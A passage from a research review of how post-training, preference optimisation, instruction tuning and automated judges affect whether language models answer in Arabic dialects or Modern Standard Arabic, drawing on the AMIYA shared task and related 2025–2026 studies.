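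Command's post-training came with a loss of dialect but a large gain in usefulness, so a developer would not want to undo all of it. It would help to know which part of post-training reduced the dialect, and whether the developer could have taught the model to follow requests without that loss.

### Why Llama 3.1 scored so differently in AMIYA

The strong result for the Llama 3.1 chat model did not hold up in a later test. For AMIYA, Robinson and colleagues chose it as the baseline because it had done relatively well in AL-QASIDA. Its average ADI2 scores were:

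| Dialect | Llama 3.1 chat model in AMIYA |
|---|---|
| Egyptian | 11.1% |
| Moroccan | 10.2% |
| Palestinian | 1.9% |
| Syrian | 1.3% |
| Saudi | 0.9% |

Besides dialect prompts, these averages include English requests for dialect, at which Llama had failed completely in AL-QASIDA, and translation into dialect, where its answers had extremely low ADI2 scores. Three of the eight parts of the test consist of dialect prompts. As a rough calculation, if all eight counted equally and Llama scored zero on the other five, an average of 11.1% for Egyptian would mean about 30% on the dialect prompts (11.1 ÷ (3/8)), so the mix of tasks could explain much of the low Egyptian score. For Saudi, the same calculation gives only 2.4%, so Llama must have answered nearly all the Saudi prompts in MSA or in something the classifier did not recognise as Saudi.

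The prompt format may also have made a difference. Developers train chat models on conversations with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. AMIYA's organisers put each prompt in the user's part of such a conversation. They note that people also prompt models with plain text, and that results can seem inconsistent because AL-QASIDA's original process did not account for this.

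A chat model that gets plain text may behave more like a base model and simply continue it. Llama's results in AL-QASIDA fit this explanation. Like the base models, it kept to the user's dialect well but could not follow English requests for a dialect, which is odd for a chat model. Robinson and colleagues do not say that this happened. Running the Llama chat model on the original AL-QASIDA prompts, both as plain text and in its chat format, would test the explanation. The test would take little compute because the model is small, and the weights are public.

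If the format explains the difference, Llama is no longer a counterexample to the claim about post-training, but it would not support the claim either without a fair comparison of its two versions. For now, the evidence comes mainly from the two Command models, which are from the same developer.

### What a few examples can do

A model that writes MSA by default may still be able to write dialect. Robinson and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompting, which puts sample requests and answers before the real request. When they gave Command-R+ five examples in the target dialect, its ADI2 scores rose for both kinds of prompt and in every genre.

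Most of the Egyptian Arabic in Command-R+'s answers must have come from its earlier training, because prompting does not change a model's weights and five examples cannot teach it the Egyptian vocabulary for a new subject. The model had already been through post-training, so whatever effect that had on its dialect, it had not erased the model's ability to write Egyptian Arabic.

The number of examples correlated more strongly with ADI2 for the English prompts (0.32) than for the dialect prompts (0.12), probably because an English prompt contains no dialect for the model to pick up, so the examples supply it.

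The researchers measured this improvement with ADI2, which a model could raise by copying a few common dialect words from the examples. Fluency and adherence ratings of the few-shot answers would show whether people found them better. Few users would think to write five sample conversations before asking a question, so developers would have to supply the examples. They could put them in a system prompt, but they would need a set for each dialect and a way to choose the right one.

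### Asking newer models for a named dialect

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents ArabCulture-Dialogue, a collection of 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both MSA and the country's dialect. In one task, a model had to continue a conversation with a single reply in either MSA or a named dialect. The language identification program GlotLID then checked which variety the reply was in.

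The researchers also had most of the models translate the conversations from MSA into dialect and measured the ALDi of the translations. The human translations in the collection averaged 0.61.

| Model | Identified as MSA when MSA was requested | Identified as the requested dialect | ALDi of translations into dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7% | 50.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 45.4% | 0.61 |
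| ALLaM 7B | 82.7% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Jais 2 8B | 78.9% | 20.8% | not reported |
| Command R7B Arabic | 79.4% | 18.6% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 6.4% | 0.51 |
| Hala 9B | 87.4% | 1.6% | 0.06 |

The low percentages for dialect have different causes. Hala, an Arabic-centred model, wrote translations that were almost entirely MSA, so its replies probably were too. GPT-5's translations were as dialectal as the human ones, so its 45.4% is more likely to reflect replies in a neighbouring dialect, or mistakes by GlotLID, than a habit of writing MSA. A reply counted as correct only if GlotLID gave it the exact code for the requested country's dialect. When GPT-5 was asked for MSA, GlotLID failed to recognise more than a quarter of the replies as MSA, so some of the errors may well be GlotLID's.

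Quality scores for the replies show the same pattern. Al Kautsar and colleagues used GPT-5 as an automated judge and converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In dialect, GPT-5's replies scored 0.96 and Gemini's 0.92, slightly higher than their replies in MSA. The smaller models all scored lower in dialect than in MSA. GPT-5 may have favored its own replies, but it also rated Gemini's highly.

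A translation can have a high ALDi and still convey the meaning poorly. Llama's translations had an average ALDi of 0.51, closer to the human figure than ALLaM's, but the judge gave them 1.7 out of 5 for conveying the meaning, compared with 4.2 for ALLaM's.

Models still understand dialect better than they write it. In another task, models read a conversation and chose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 chose correctly 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, while Jais 2 8B did so 74.0% of the time in MSA and 71.0% in dialect. Jais 2 evidently followed most of the dialect conversations, but GlotLID identified only about a fifth of the replies it wrote itself as the requested dialect.

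These results are most comparable to those from AL-QASIDA's English prompts, because the instructions were in English and named the dialect. The two studies used different measures, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how much models have improved. The newer results also don't show what GPT-5 does when an Egyptian writes in Egyptian Arabic and expects a reply in it without asking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

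### Dialect in the training data of Arabic models

A developer who wants more dialect in a model's answers can put more of it in the training data. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on six Arabic-centred models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and its partners, describes how the models' developers did this. It also reports that the Arabic used to pretrain the first Jais models was mainly MSA, while Jais 2 put more emphasis on dialect. Other developers built Atlas-Chat for Moroccan Arabic in Arabic script, and Nile-Chat for Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic script and Arabizi.

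The Jais 3 developers started with models that could already chat and continued their pretraining on 201.5 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. English conversations paired with translations into Arabic dialects made up 13.4% of this text, of which about 6 points were English, 3.5 were Arabizi and 4 were dialect in Arabic script. A separate Arabizi collection made up another 12.5%. Software wrote nearly all of this material. The language model GLM-5 translated the conversations, Jais 2 wrote a second version, and an automated judge scored both for dialect, meaning and naturalness. This method produces far more dialect than human translators could, but the new model may pick up any oddities in the software's dialect.

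*Jais 3* also shows how developers can unintentionally lose dialect when they filter out low-quality text before training. The default settings would have removed 12% of the paired dialect conversations. They would also have removed all of the Arabizi, because the filter treats text with too few Arabic letters as junk. A list of offensive words had matched parts of ordinary words such as *zabūn* ("customer"), and correcting the list recovered 76% of the dialect documents it had removed. The developers adjusted the settings for each source, but a team that used one filter for everything could end up with a model biased towards MSA before post-training began.

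The developers assembled 33.4 million examples for instruction tuning. The dialect group, which includes Arabizi and dialect identification exercises, contains 5.9 million of these, or 18%, but only 2% of the tokens because its examples are short. A developer could therefore describe the same data as 18% or 2% dialect, depending on whether they count examples or tokens. Neither figure gives the share that the models saw, since the developers used only part of the collection and weighted each source separately.

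In the later stages, a short round of preference training targets endless repetition, and it cut the average rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that software can check, in mathematics, code, instruction following, grammatical analysis and the placing of vowel marks. Dialect is not on this list, and the last two areas are school skills closely tied to formal Arabic. Training on them might make the models write more MSA in ordinary conversation, or it might have no effect outside those tasks.

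Al Kautsar and colleagues showed on a small scale that instruction tuning alone can change which variety a model writes. They gave three multilingual chat models further supervised training, with no preference training. For Llama 3.1, the share of replies identified as the requested dialect rose from 6.4% to 12.7%, and the share identified as MSA when MSA was requested fell from 78.5% to 70.0%. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 moved in the same directions, though Gemma only slightly. Supervised training on MSA examples could plausibly shift a model towards MSA in the same way.

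### Separating instruction tuning from preference training

Comparing a base model with its chat version cannot show which stage changed the answers, because the chat version has usually been through both instruction tuning and preference training. The right fix depends on the stage. If models learn to answer in MSA from the example answers used in instruction tuning, developers need more examples in dialect. Those examples may not help for long if preference training is responsible, because training with a reward model that favours MSA can shift the answers back.

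To tell the two apart, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. They could ask every checkpoint the same questions in the same format, but base models would still tend to continue the question instead of answering it. A way around this is to measure the probability that each checkpoint assigns to a ready-made answer. For the coffee stain, they would use the Egyptian question and compare the log probabilities of the MSA and Egyptian answers. These numbers are invented:

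| Checkpoint | MSA answer | Egyptian answer | MSA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | −30 | −27 | −3 |
| After instruction tuning | −18 | −22 | 4 |
| After preference training | −17 | −24 | 7 |

The base model favours the Egyptian answer by 3 points, and the finished model favours the MSA answer by 7. Instruction tuning accounts for 7 points of this 10-point shift and preference training for 3. Researchers would need hundreds of such pairs for each dialect. They should also collect answers that the two later checkpoints write themselves, since probabilities do not always predict what a model writes.

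A shift toward Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) during preference training would not prove that raters disliked dialect, since the better answers may have been in MSA more often. To test for that, a developer could train two copies of the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, one on the original preference pairs and the other on pairs in which MSA and dialect answers are preferred equally often.

Some developers already train in suitable stages. *Command R7B Arabic* (2025) describes a Cohere model that went through instruction tuning, then preference training on a fixed set of answers, and then further rounds of preference training. After each phase, the developers merged several specialised models into one, so a change between two stages could also come from the merging. They started from Command R7B, which had already learned from a large multilingual collection that included Arabic.

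The Jais 3 developers have released checkpoints from every stage for all six models, so outsiders could now compare the stages. The comparison would show how instruction tuning and the rewards for checkable answers each affect dialect. It would reveal little about the effect of raters' preferences, because the only preference training was a round to reduce repetition. The starting point is also unusual, since these models had already been through a round of post-training before they were trained on most of their Arabic data. A cleaner test would need a developer to release the checkpoints from just before and just after training on ordinary Arabic preference pairs.

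## Training with a reward for dialect

Preference training can push a chat model towards dialect instead of MSA. For the AMIYA contest, a team from the National University of Singapore (NUS-IDS) trained models on preference pairs in which the preferred answer was always the one in the right dialect. Afterwards, the models wrote much more dialect but translated worse, and native speakers found many of their answers hard to understand.

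### The AMIYA contest

Robinson and colleagues published the results of AMIYA, a contest covering the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia and Syria, in March 2026. Six teams entered 45 systems, counting a model once for each dialect it was entered in. Five teams could start from any openly available model but could train it only on text from 17 sources that the organisers supplied. The sixth, which worked on Syrian, trained on captions from Turkish television shows dubbed into that dialect.

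The systems had to reply to prompts in dialect, answer English prompts in a named dialect, and translate between dialect and English or MSA. The organisers scored dialect with ADI2 and translations with chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words it shares with a reference.

Native speakers also rated 100 answers from each team's main system in each dialect, from 1 to 3 for adherence and from 1 to 5 for fluency. All three raters co-wrote the contest paper. They were judging other people's systems, so they had no obvious reason to favour one, but each dialect had only one rater, so there was no way to check whether another speaker would have agreed. The raters did not score dialectal fidelity, so a fluent answer in MSA could get full marks from them, and only ADI2 would count against it.

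### How NUS-IDS built its preference pairs

In *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026) describe making their pairs without human raters. They first trained a classifier on about 300,000 sentences to tell the five dialects and MSA apart. On sentences held back from training, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, ranged from 0.83 for Saudi to 0.94 for Palestinian. They also trained a translator on about 697,000 sentences, some of them filled in by machine translation.

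Next, to get answers to label, they combined AL-QASIDA's prompts for summarising, paraphrasing and story writing with dialectal sentences from the contest data. Several models answered these prompts, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contest's organisers also used AL-QASIDA to build their dialect prompts, so the training data probably included some of the test's wording.

The classifier then labelled the dialect of each answer. When an answer was in the wrong variety, the translator converted it and the classifier checked the result. For example, if a model answered the Egyptian question about the coffee stain in MSA, the translator turned the answer into Egyptian. If the classifier labelled the translation as Egyptian, the translation became the winning answer and the MSA original became the losing one. The team collected about 9,600 pairs this way.

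Both papers call the last step reinforcement learning, but the algorithm was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. For each pair, it minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β × [Δ(winner) − Δ(loser)])

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since training began, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as Δ for the winning answer increases relative to Δ for the losing answer.

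A win rate of P implies a gap of ln(P/(1 − P)), which is only 0.41 at 60% but grows without limit as P approaches 1. In the NUS-IDS pairs, the right dialect wins every time, so a larger gap always lowers the loss a little more and the loss never reaches a minimum. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards dialect until the developer ends it. The team stopped after three passes through the data.

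### More dialect, worse translation

To isolate the effect of DPO, Gollapalli and colleagues tested four models before and after it, on about 50 examples per dialect. The reference answers came from a GPT model:

| Model before DPO | ALDi before | ALDi after | chrF++ before | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 0.17 | 0.69 | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| The same, trained to translate | 0.17 | 0.65 | 32.9 | 24.9 |
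| Qwen 2.5 7B chat model | 0.14 | 0.42 | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| The same, trained to translate | 0.24 | 0.58 | 30.2 | 23.9 |

All four models became much more dialectal and moved further from the reference answers. The contest results allow a similar comparison on a larger test, because the organisers' baseline was the Llama chat model from which the team's main entry started:

| Dialect | ADI2, baseline | ADI2, after DPO | English to dialect, baseline | English to dialect, after DPO | Dialect to English, baseline | Dialect to English, after DPO |
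|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 10.2% | 70.1% | 23.9 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 19.2 |
| Egyptian | 11.1% | 62.9% | 30.3 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 19.0 |
| Palestinian | 1.9% | 12.2% | 32.4 | 12.1 | 52.5 | 20.4 |
| Syrian | 1.3% | 10.2% | 31.6 | 11.9 | 49.5 | 18.9 |
| Saudi | 0.9% | 7.3% | 35.5 | 13.2 | 56.4 | 20.1 |

Two further NUS-IDS entries were Qwen-based translators, one trained with DPO and one without. The contest paper describes them as the same translator, but according to Gollapalli and colleagues, the entry without DPO started from a newer and smaller Qwen model, so the differences in their scores cannot be attributed to DPO alone. For Moroccan, ADI2 was 32.0% without DPO and 68.5% with it; for Egyptian, it was 0.6% without and 56.0% with. The English-to-Moroccan translation score was 24.0 without DPO and 11.9 with it.

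The lower scores for translation into dialect could overstate the damage, because the baseline and some of the reference translations were close to MSA, which gave the baseline an advantage over a system that wrote real dialect. But this doesn't explain why the English-to-Moroccan score fell from 17.6 to 4.6 on the test's travel phrases, which are properly dialectal, or why scores for translation into English fell by more than half in every dialect.

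Gollapalli and colleagues found one reason for this when they read some of the outputs. When asked to translate into English, the models sometimes wrote dialect in Latin letters instead. According to the team's description, none of the training pairs included a request for English or MSA, so the models never trained on a case where dialect was the wrong choice. A model trained this way might also use Egyptian dialect instead of MSA in a letter to a ministry.

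### What native speakers thought of the answers

Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*, took a more conventional approach. The contest paper credits this team's results to continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning. According to the team's own list, its main systems had instruction tuning only, and continued pretraining went into just one extra entry each for Egyptian and Palestinian. In the table, the NUS-IDS score comes first in each cell:

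| Dialect | ADI2 | Fluency, of 5 | Adherence, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 70.1% / 56.9% | 1.43 / 3.20 | 1.40 / 2.04 |
| Egyptian | 62.9% / 44.5% | 2.22 / 3.59 | 1.92 / 2.07 |
| Palestinian | 12.2% / 9.5% | 2.40 / 3.48 | 1.17 / 1.61 |
| Syrian | 10.2% / 17.8% | 2.46 / 3.43 | 1.18 / 1.62 |
| Saudi | 7.3% / 10.1% | 2.83 / 3.37 | 2.05 / 2.10 |

NUS-IDS had the higher ADI2 in three dialects, but MBZUAI had better human ratings in all five. The difference in ratings was largest in Moroccan, where the NUS-IDS average for fluency was close to the lowest possible score. Both teams' Moroccan systems came from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, so a stronger starting model is unlikely to explain the gap.

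NUS-IDS's fluency was highest in Saudi, where its ADI2 was lowest, and fell with each rise in ADI2 across the other dialects, reaching its lowest in Moroccan. MBZUAI's scores don't follow this order. Five dialects and three raters are too few to establish a rule, and a high ADI2 is harder to reach in some dialects than in others. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if gains in dialect had reduced the model's coherence.

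The NUS-IDS system failed in some cases, but its adherence in Egyptian and Saudi was close to MBZUAI's. The contest paper prints both systems' answers to an English request to explain, in Egyptian, how to find the closest match to an image. The NUS-IDS answer mixed several dialects but got full marks for adherence, while MBZUAI's was in English and got the lowest score on both scales.

### How a bad answer gets a high dialect score

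A dialect classifier looks for features of a variety, and an answer can have plenty of them without making sense. These two replies to the coffee stain question are constructed. The first strings together common Egyptian words:

أيوه طبعاً، القهوة دي حاجة كويسة أوي، وبعدين مش كده برضه عشان البقعة عايزة على طول.

("Yes, of course, this coffee is a very good thing, and then isn't it so too because the stain wants right away.") The second repeats the question in slightly different words:

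عايز تعرف إزاي تشيل بقعة القهوة من القميص الأبيض؟ دي بقعة قهوة على قميص أبيض.

("You want to know how to get the coffee stain out of the white shirt? That's a coffee stain on a white shirt.") Both are full of Egyptian features and would probably get a high ADI2 score, while a correct answer in MSA would score close to zero.

ADI2 ignores exact copies of the prompt but still scores reworded copies. The models behind the score were also trained on newspaper comments and tweets, which contained little nonsense in Egyptian Arabic, so the training gave them little basis for recognizing it.

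The raters found both kinds of failure in real outputs. One prompt asked in Syrian dialect what Syrian *sfiha* is. *Sfiha* is a well-known Levantine dish, but the word also means a plate, including a tectonic plate. The NUS-IDS system replied with surface areas and continents, and the system trained on television captions mostly repeated the question. Both answers got 3 out of 5 for fluency and 1 out of 3 for adherence.

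Gollapalli and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to their pairs, which rewarded only the right dialect. The way they made the pairs may have added to the problem. Many winning answers had passed through their own translator, while the losing answers came directly from models such as GPT-4o. If the translator made the text clumsier, DPO was rewarding clumsy text along with dialect. Native speakers could check this by rating both answers in a sample of pairs for coherence alone. If the winners were less coherent, a better translator might restore much of the quality without changing the reward.

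### Rewarding quality as well

The obvious remedy is to reward good content along with dialect, but an experiment on English shows that the weight given to each matters. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Their reward gave 80% of the weight to a detector of dialect features and 20% to two measures of whether the answer kept the meaning of a reference.

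One of the algorithms, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. According to the detector, GRPO produced the highest density of dialect features. But an automated judge that compared the outputs of three algorithms rated GRPO's the least dialectal in all three varieties. Human raters most often picked the DPO version as the most dialectal for Indian and Northern British English. These comparisons used one model, 25 prompts and two raters per variety, so they are suggestive at best.

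The NUS-IDS models had at least become more dialectal by an independent measure, but optimisation against the detector in DiaLLM did not reliably achieve this. Painter and colleagues suggest that the problem is the detector's list of features, which records what occurs in a variety rather than what makes a speaker sound local.

The way a developer combines the two rewards also matters. Suppose a model that is still weak in Egyptian writes three answers, and each gets a dialect score and a quality score between 0 and 1. The scores are invented:

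| Answer | Dialect | Quality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian words with little meaning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Excellent advice in MSA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Useful advice in clumsy, light Egyptian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Adding the scores ranks the third answer last, although it is the only one that makes progress on both goals, while multiplying them ranks it first. In a sum, an extra tenth of a point for dialect raises the reward by the same amount however bad the answer is, so a model can make up for nonsense with more dialect. In a product, the same increase raises the reward less when quality is low, and a meaningless answer gets almost no reward.

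The scores also depend on how the reward is weighted. If dialect made up 80% of the reward, as in DiaLLM, the three answers would score 0.76, 0.28 and 0.50, and the string of Egyptian words would rank first by a wide margin.

Multiplying the scores lets an error in either one affect the whole reward. For example, ADI2 takes points from a good Syrian answer because it could also be Palestinian, and multiplying would reduce the whole reward accordingly. Multiplying also gives excellent MSA almost no reward, which would be a mistake for a formal letter. To avoid this, the developer would first have to decide which variety each request calls for and score the answer against that. The teams discussed here either left quality out of the reward or added the scores, so the case for multiplying is based on arithmetic rather than a trial.

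Averages have the same weakness when developers use them to choose between models. Gaber and colleagues chose their systems by the average of two ADI2 scores and a translation score. Before any training, the base version of Fanar had the best average for Egyptian, even though its ADI2 was 0.72 on prompts in Egyptian and only 0.03 on English prompts that asked for Egyptian. The researchers acknowledge that an average can hide such trade-offs.

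DPO has no separate reward to multiply, so a developer who uses it would have to change the pairs. Some pairs could contain two Egyptian answers, with the coherent one beating the incoherent one. In others, the user could ask for English or a formal letter, and the dialectal answer would lose. A model trained on these pairs could no longer lower its loss by writing dialect regardless of the request. This is a proposal, but it follows directly from what went wrong with the NUS-IDS pairs.

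### Instruction tuning on dialect

The MBZUAI results suggest that much of the gain in dialect does not require a reward. Gaber and colleagues tuned their models on about 421,000 translation examples and 7,400 examples of answers in dialect, for which larger language models had written either the answer or the question. In Moroccan, the ADI2 score was 56.9%, compared with 10.2% for the organisers' baseline. Translation scores were slightly lower than the baseline's, at 22.7 against 23.9 from English and 44.9 against 45.9 into English.

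By this measure, MBZUAI achieved about three-quarters of NUS-IDS's gain in Moroccan dialect with hardly any loss in translation. The comparison slightly favours MBZUAI because translation made up nearly all of the tuning data. But MBZUAI also did better in the human ratings, which used prompts other than translation.

A smaller project on Saudi Arabic used no translation data. Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM model on 5,466 synthetic instructions and answers, less a tenth kept for testing. Half were in the Hijazi dialect of western Saudi Arabia and half in the Najdi dialect of the centre. In one version, a tag before each instruction named the dialect.

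With the tags, the share of answers that a classifier labelled as Gulf Arabic rose from 48% to 84%, and the classifier's average probability for MSA fell from 33% to 6%. Similarity to the reference answers also rose, from 21.3 to 24.8 chrF++, so the model used more dialect without losing content, at least on prompts like those it had trained on. Without the tags, the Gulf share was nearly as high, at 81%.

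Native Saudi speakers rated 40 answers per model. The original ALLaM was not among the models they rated, so there is no human comparison of the model before and after tuning. The ratings are still useful as a check on the classifier:

| Model | Labelled as Gulf Arabic | Human score for dialect | Human score for fluency | Human score for doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, tuned with tags | 84% | 69% | 75% | 92% |
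| AceGPT v2 8B | 68% | 29% | 32% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 28% | 31% | 73% |

The classifier labelled about two-thirds of the answers from AceGPT and Llama as Gulf Arabic, but Saudi speakers gave the same models less than a third of the available marks for dialect. If a developer used this classifier as a reward, many answers would earn the reward before any training, despite not satisfying Saudi speakers. The classifier also has only one label for the whole Gulf, so it cannot detect whether a Hijazi user got a Najdi answer.

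Tuning on a small synthetic set may have made the answers more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each answer overlaps with the others, rose from 0.02 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the share of distinct word pairs also rose, from 0.76 to 0.89, which suggests more variety. Finding out whether the model had learned Saudi Arabic or a set of stock Saudi phrases would require reading the answers.

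### Merging adapters and choosing among answers

Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, trained two separate adapters (small sets of additional weights) for Jais 2, one to learn dialect from plain dialectal text and the other to learn meaning from translations between dialect and English. They then merged the adapters with a method that resolves conflicts where the two would change a weight in opposite directions.

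For Moroccan, they measured ADI2 on dialect prompts and chrF++ on translation, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of Jais 2 | ADI2 | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Dialect adapter only | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Translation adapter only | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Both adapters merged | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The merged model kept most of the gain in dialect and translated slightly better than the model with only the translation adapter. The researchers also tried a small Llama 3.2 model for Syrian. It had a higher ADI2 score than Jais 2 (0.78 against 0.33), but they rejected it because its translation score was lower (0.14 against 0.43).

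In their last step, each time the model answers a prompt, it writes 20 candidates and the software returns the one with the highest ADI2. For Moroccan, this raised ADI2 on dialect prompts from 0.38 to 0.51 and lowered the translation score from 0.44 to 0.40. Part of the rise comes from the team selecting answers with the same measure that the contest used to score them. Selection also makes each answer take several times longer to produce.

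Choosing among a fixed number of answers limits how far optimisation can go, whereas DPO has no such fixed limit. An answer can be chosen only if the model wrote it, so choosing from 20 can make any answer at most 20 times as likely as before. If the model writes a particular piece of nonsense once in 10,000 attempts, a user will see it at most once in 500 answers.

Alali and Issam also tried selecting by ADI2 and chrF++ together. The combination gave an ADI2 of only 0.29 on dialect prompts, lower than with no selection, and did not improve translation. They suggest that chrF++ favours more neutral or standard Arabic. A quality measure that scores MSA higher can therefore cancel out a reward for dialect, and a reward model that penalises dialect would do the same.

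The Moroccan system did well on every measure in the contest. Its ADI2 score was 67.9%, close to that of NUS-IDS, but its average fluency was 3.37, the highest of any team, and its adherence was 1.97. A system can therefore score high on ADI2 and still write readable Moroccan Arabic.

The same recipe worked much less well for Saudi. The system had the highest Saudi ADI2 in the contest, 46.4%, compared with 14.6% for the next best. But it scored only 1.12 out of 3 for adherence, 2.38 out of 5 for fluency, and almost zero for translation from Saudi into English. The translation adapter had learned from only 1,000 Saudi sentences, compared with 10,000 for Moroccan, which may explain the failure to translate. It doesn't explain the poor adherence, because the Syrian system had 120,600 translated sentences and scored only 1.15 for adherence. The rater described the Saudi answers as phrases that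 people use in conversation, but without coherent sentences.

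## How automated judges score dialectal answers

The Saudi answers with the highest ADI2 in the AMIYA contest lacked coherent sentences, a problem that ADI2 cannot detect. An automated judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It can assess meaning and fluency as well as dialect, and it costs far less than a human rater. Developers can use judges to score benchmarks. They can also use them to choose training data and label preference pairs, and a judge's preference for MSA or dialect can then carry over into the next chat model.

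### From a judge's choice to a training signal

To label a preference pair, a developer gives the judge a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. The judge's choice replaces a rater's label, and the rest of preference training is unchanged.

A single judge may be more consistent than a group of raters, which can make a small preference matter more. Raters who choose MSA over equally good Egyptian answers 60% of the time produce a reward gap of about 0.41. But a judge that leans only slightly towards MSA may choose it in nearly every close pair. If it does so in a hypothetical 90% of them, the reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With a β of 0.5 and a chat model that starts with an even split, the new odds of a dialectal answer are (1/9)², or 1 to 81. About 1% of answers would be in dialect, compared with 31% under the raters' labels. Developers should therefore measure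 a judge's preference before using its labels.

Judges can also influence pretraining. *Jais 3* used one to score machine-written dialect conversations. If a judge gives higher scores to stiff dialect that stays close to MSA, and developers keep the highest-scoring conversations, the next model will learn to write that way.

When a benchmark question has a known answer, the variety of Arabic used in the response should hardly matter. For these questions, the Jais 3 developers had a judge find the final answer in a model's response and compare it with the answer key, so a response in Egyptian can pass as easily as one in MSA if the judge understands both. They also had three judges check the benchmarks and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as flawed. One answer key listed NATO as having 15 members, although it now has 32.

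### How the prompt sets the penalty

Advice, stories and translations have no single correct answer, so the judge's prompt has to specify what makes an answer good. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested 16 language models on translation between English and 16 varieties of Arabic. Their judge, GPT-5-nano, scored translations from 0 to 100 for meaning and grammar. Its instructions were to subtract 50 points if the dialect was completely wrong, for example if the translation was in MSA instead of dialect.

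Under this rule, a perfect MSA translation gets 50 when the target is Egyptian. An Egyptian translation with serious errors can score 55 and beat it. Without the deduction, the MSA translation would win by 45 points. The prompt does not specify how much to subtract when half the sentence is in MSA, so the judge has to decide.

Averaging separate scores also puts a price on dialect. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score answers from 1 to 5 for dialect authenticity, fluency, coherence and MSA formality. They averaged the first three to measure quality and used MSA formality only to detect drift towards MSA. These are invented scores for two answers to the Egyptian coffee stain question:

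| Item | Perfect MSA answer | Awkward, partly complete Egyptian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 1 | 5 |
| Fluency | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence | 5 | 3 |
| Average of all three | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Average of fluency and coherence | 5 | 3 |

The two answers tie when the score includes authenticity, but the MSA answer wins easily without it. Dialect is not part of the descriptions of fluency and coherence, so a model would get no credit for answering in Egyptian Arabic under a general quality rubric with only those two items.

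Some prompts let the judge decide how to weight its criteria. Al Kautsar and colleagues had GPT-5 score translations between MSA and dialect for meaning, fluency, terminology and use of the right variety, and then give an overall score, without telling it how to combine the four. When an early Jais model translated into dialect, its output was mostly MSA, with an average ALDi of 0.11. GPT-5 gave it 4.0 for meaning, 3.5 for fluency and 4.2 for terminology, but only 1.5 for variety. These scores average 3.3, but the overall score was 2.4, so GPT-5 evidently gave variety more than a quarter of the weight.

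### Misjudging dialect and preferring MSA

An automated judge can make two different mistakes with dialect. It can misjudge whether a text is good dialect, for example by accepting Syrian words in an Egyptian answer or by giving nonsense a high score for fluency. It can also correctly rate an Egyptian answer as good dialect and still prefer an equally good MSA answer. This preference corresponds to the dialect penalty in reward models.

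Researchers can detect whether a judge misjudges dialect by comparing its scores with those of native speakers. To detect a preference for MSA, they again need matched answers in both varieties. Agreement with native speakers would not rule out such a preference, because the speakers might share it.

### Agreement in four dialects

Al Kautsar and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores with human ratings for a sample of Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati translations. They do not give the sample size with the results, but every average is a multiple of 0.04, which suggests 25 translations for each combination of dialect, model and direction. The table shows the average difference between judge and human on translations from MSA into dialect, where the largest possible difference is 4 points. Each cell gives meaning first and fluency second:

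| Dialect | GPT-5's translations | ALLaM 7B's | Qwen3 8B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 0.04 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 1.52 / 0.48 |
| Egyptian | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 1.28 | 1.28 / 0.72 |
| Lebanese | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.72 |
| Emirati | 0.04 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 1.68 | 0.92 / 3.40 |

The judge agreed most closely with people about its own translations. Most of these were very good, so the judge and the people both gave scores near the top of the scale and had little room to disagree. Agreement on meaning was lowest for Qwen3, whose translations were much weaker. A judge is most useful for telling good answers from bad ones, and close agreement on excellent translations is weak evidence of how well it does this.

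GPT-5 and the human rater disagreed unusually strongly about the fluency of Qwen3's Emirati translations. Their scores differed by 3.40 on average, so they were usually at opposite ends of the scale. Qwen3's translations into dialect were mostly MSA, with an average ALDi of 0.10 across all countries. Perhaps only one of the two raters gave credit for fluent MSA, but the published figures don't show which one gave the higher scores.

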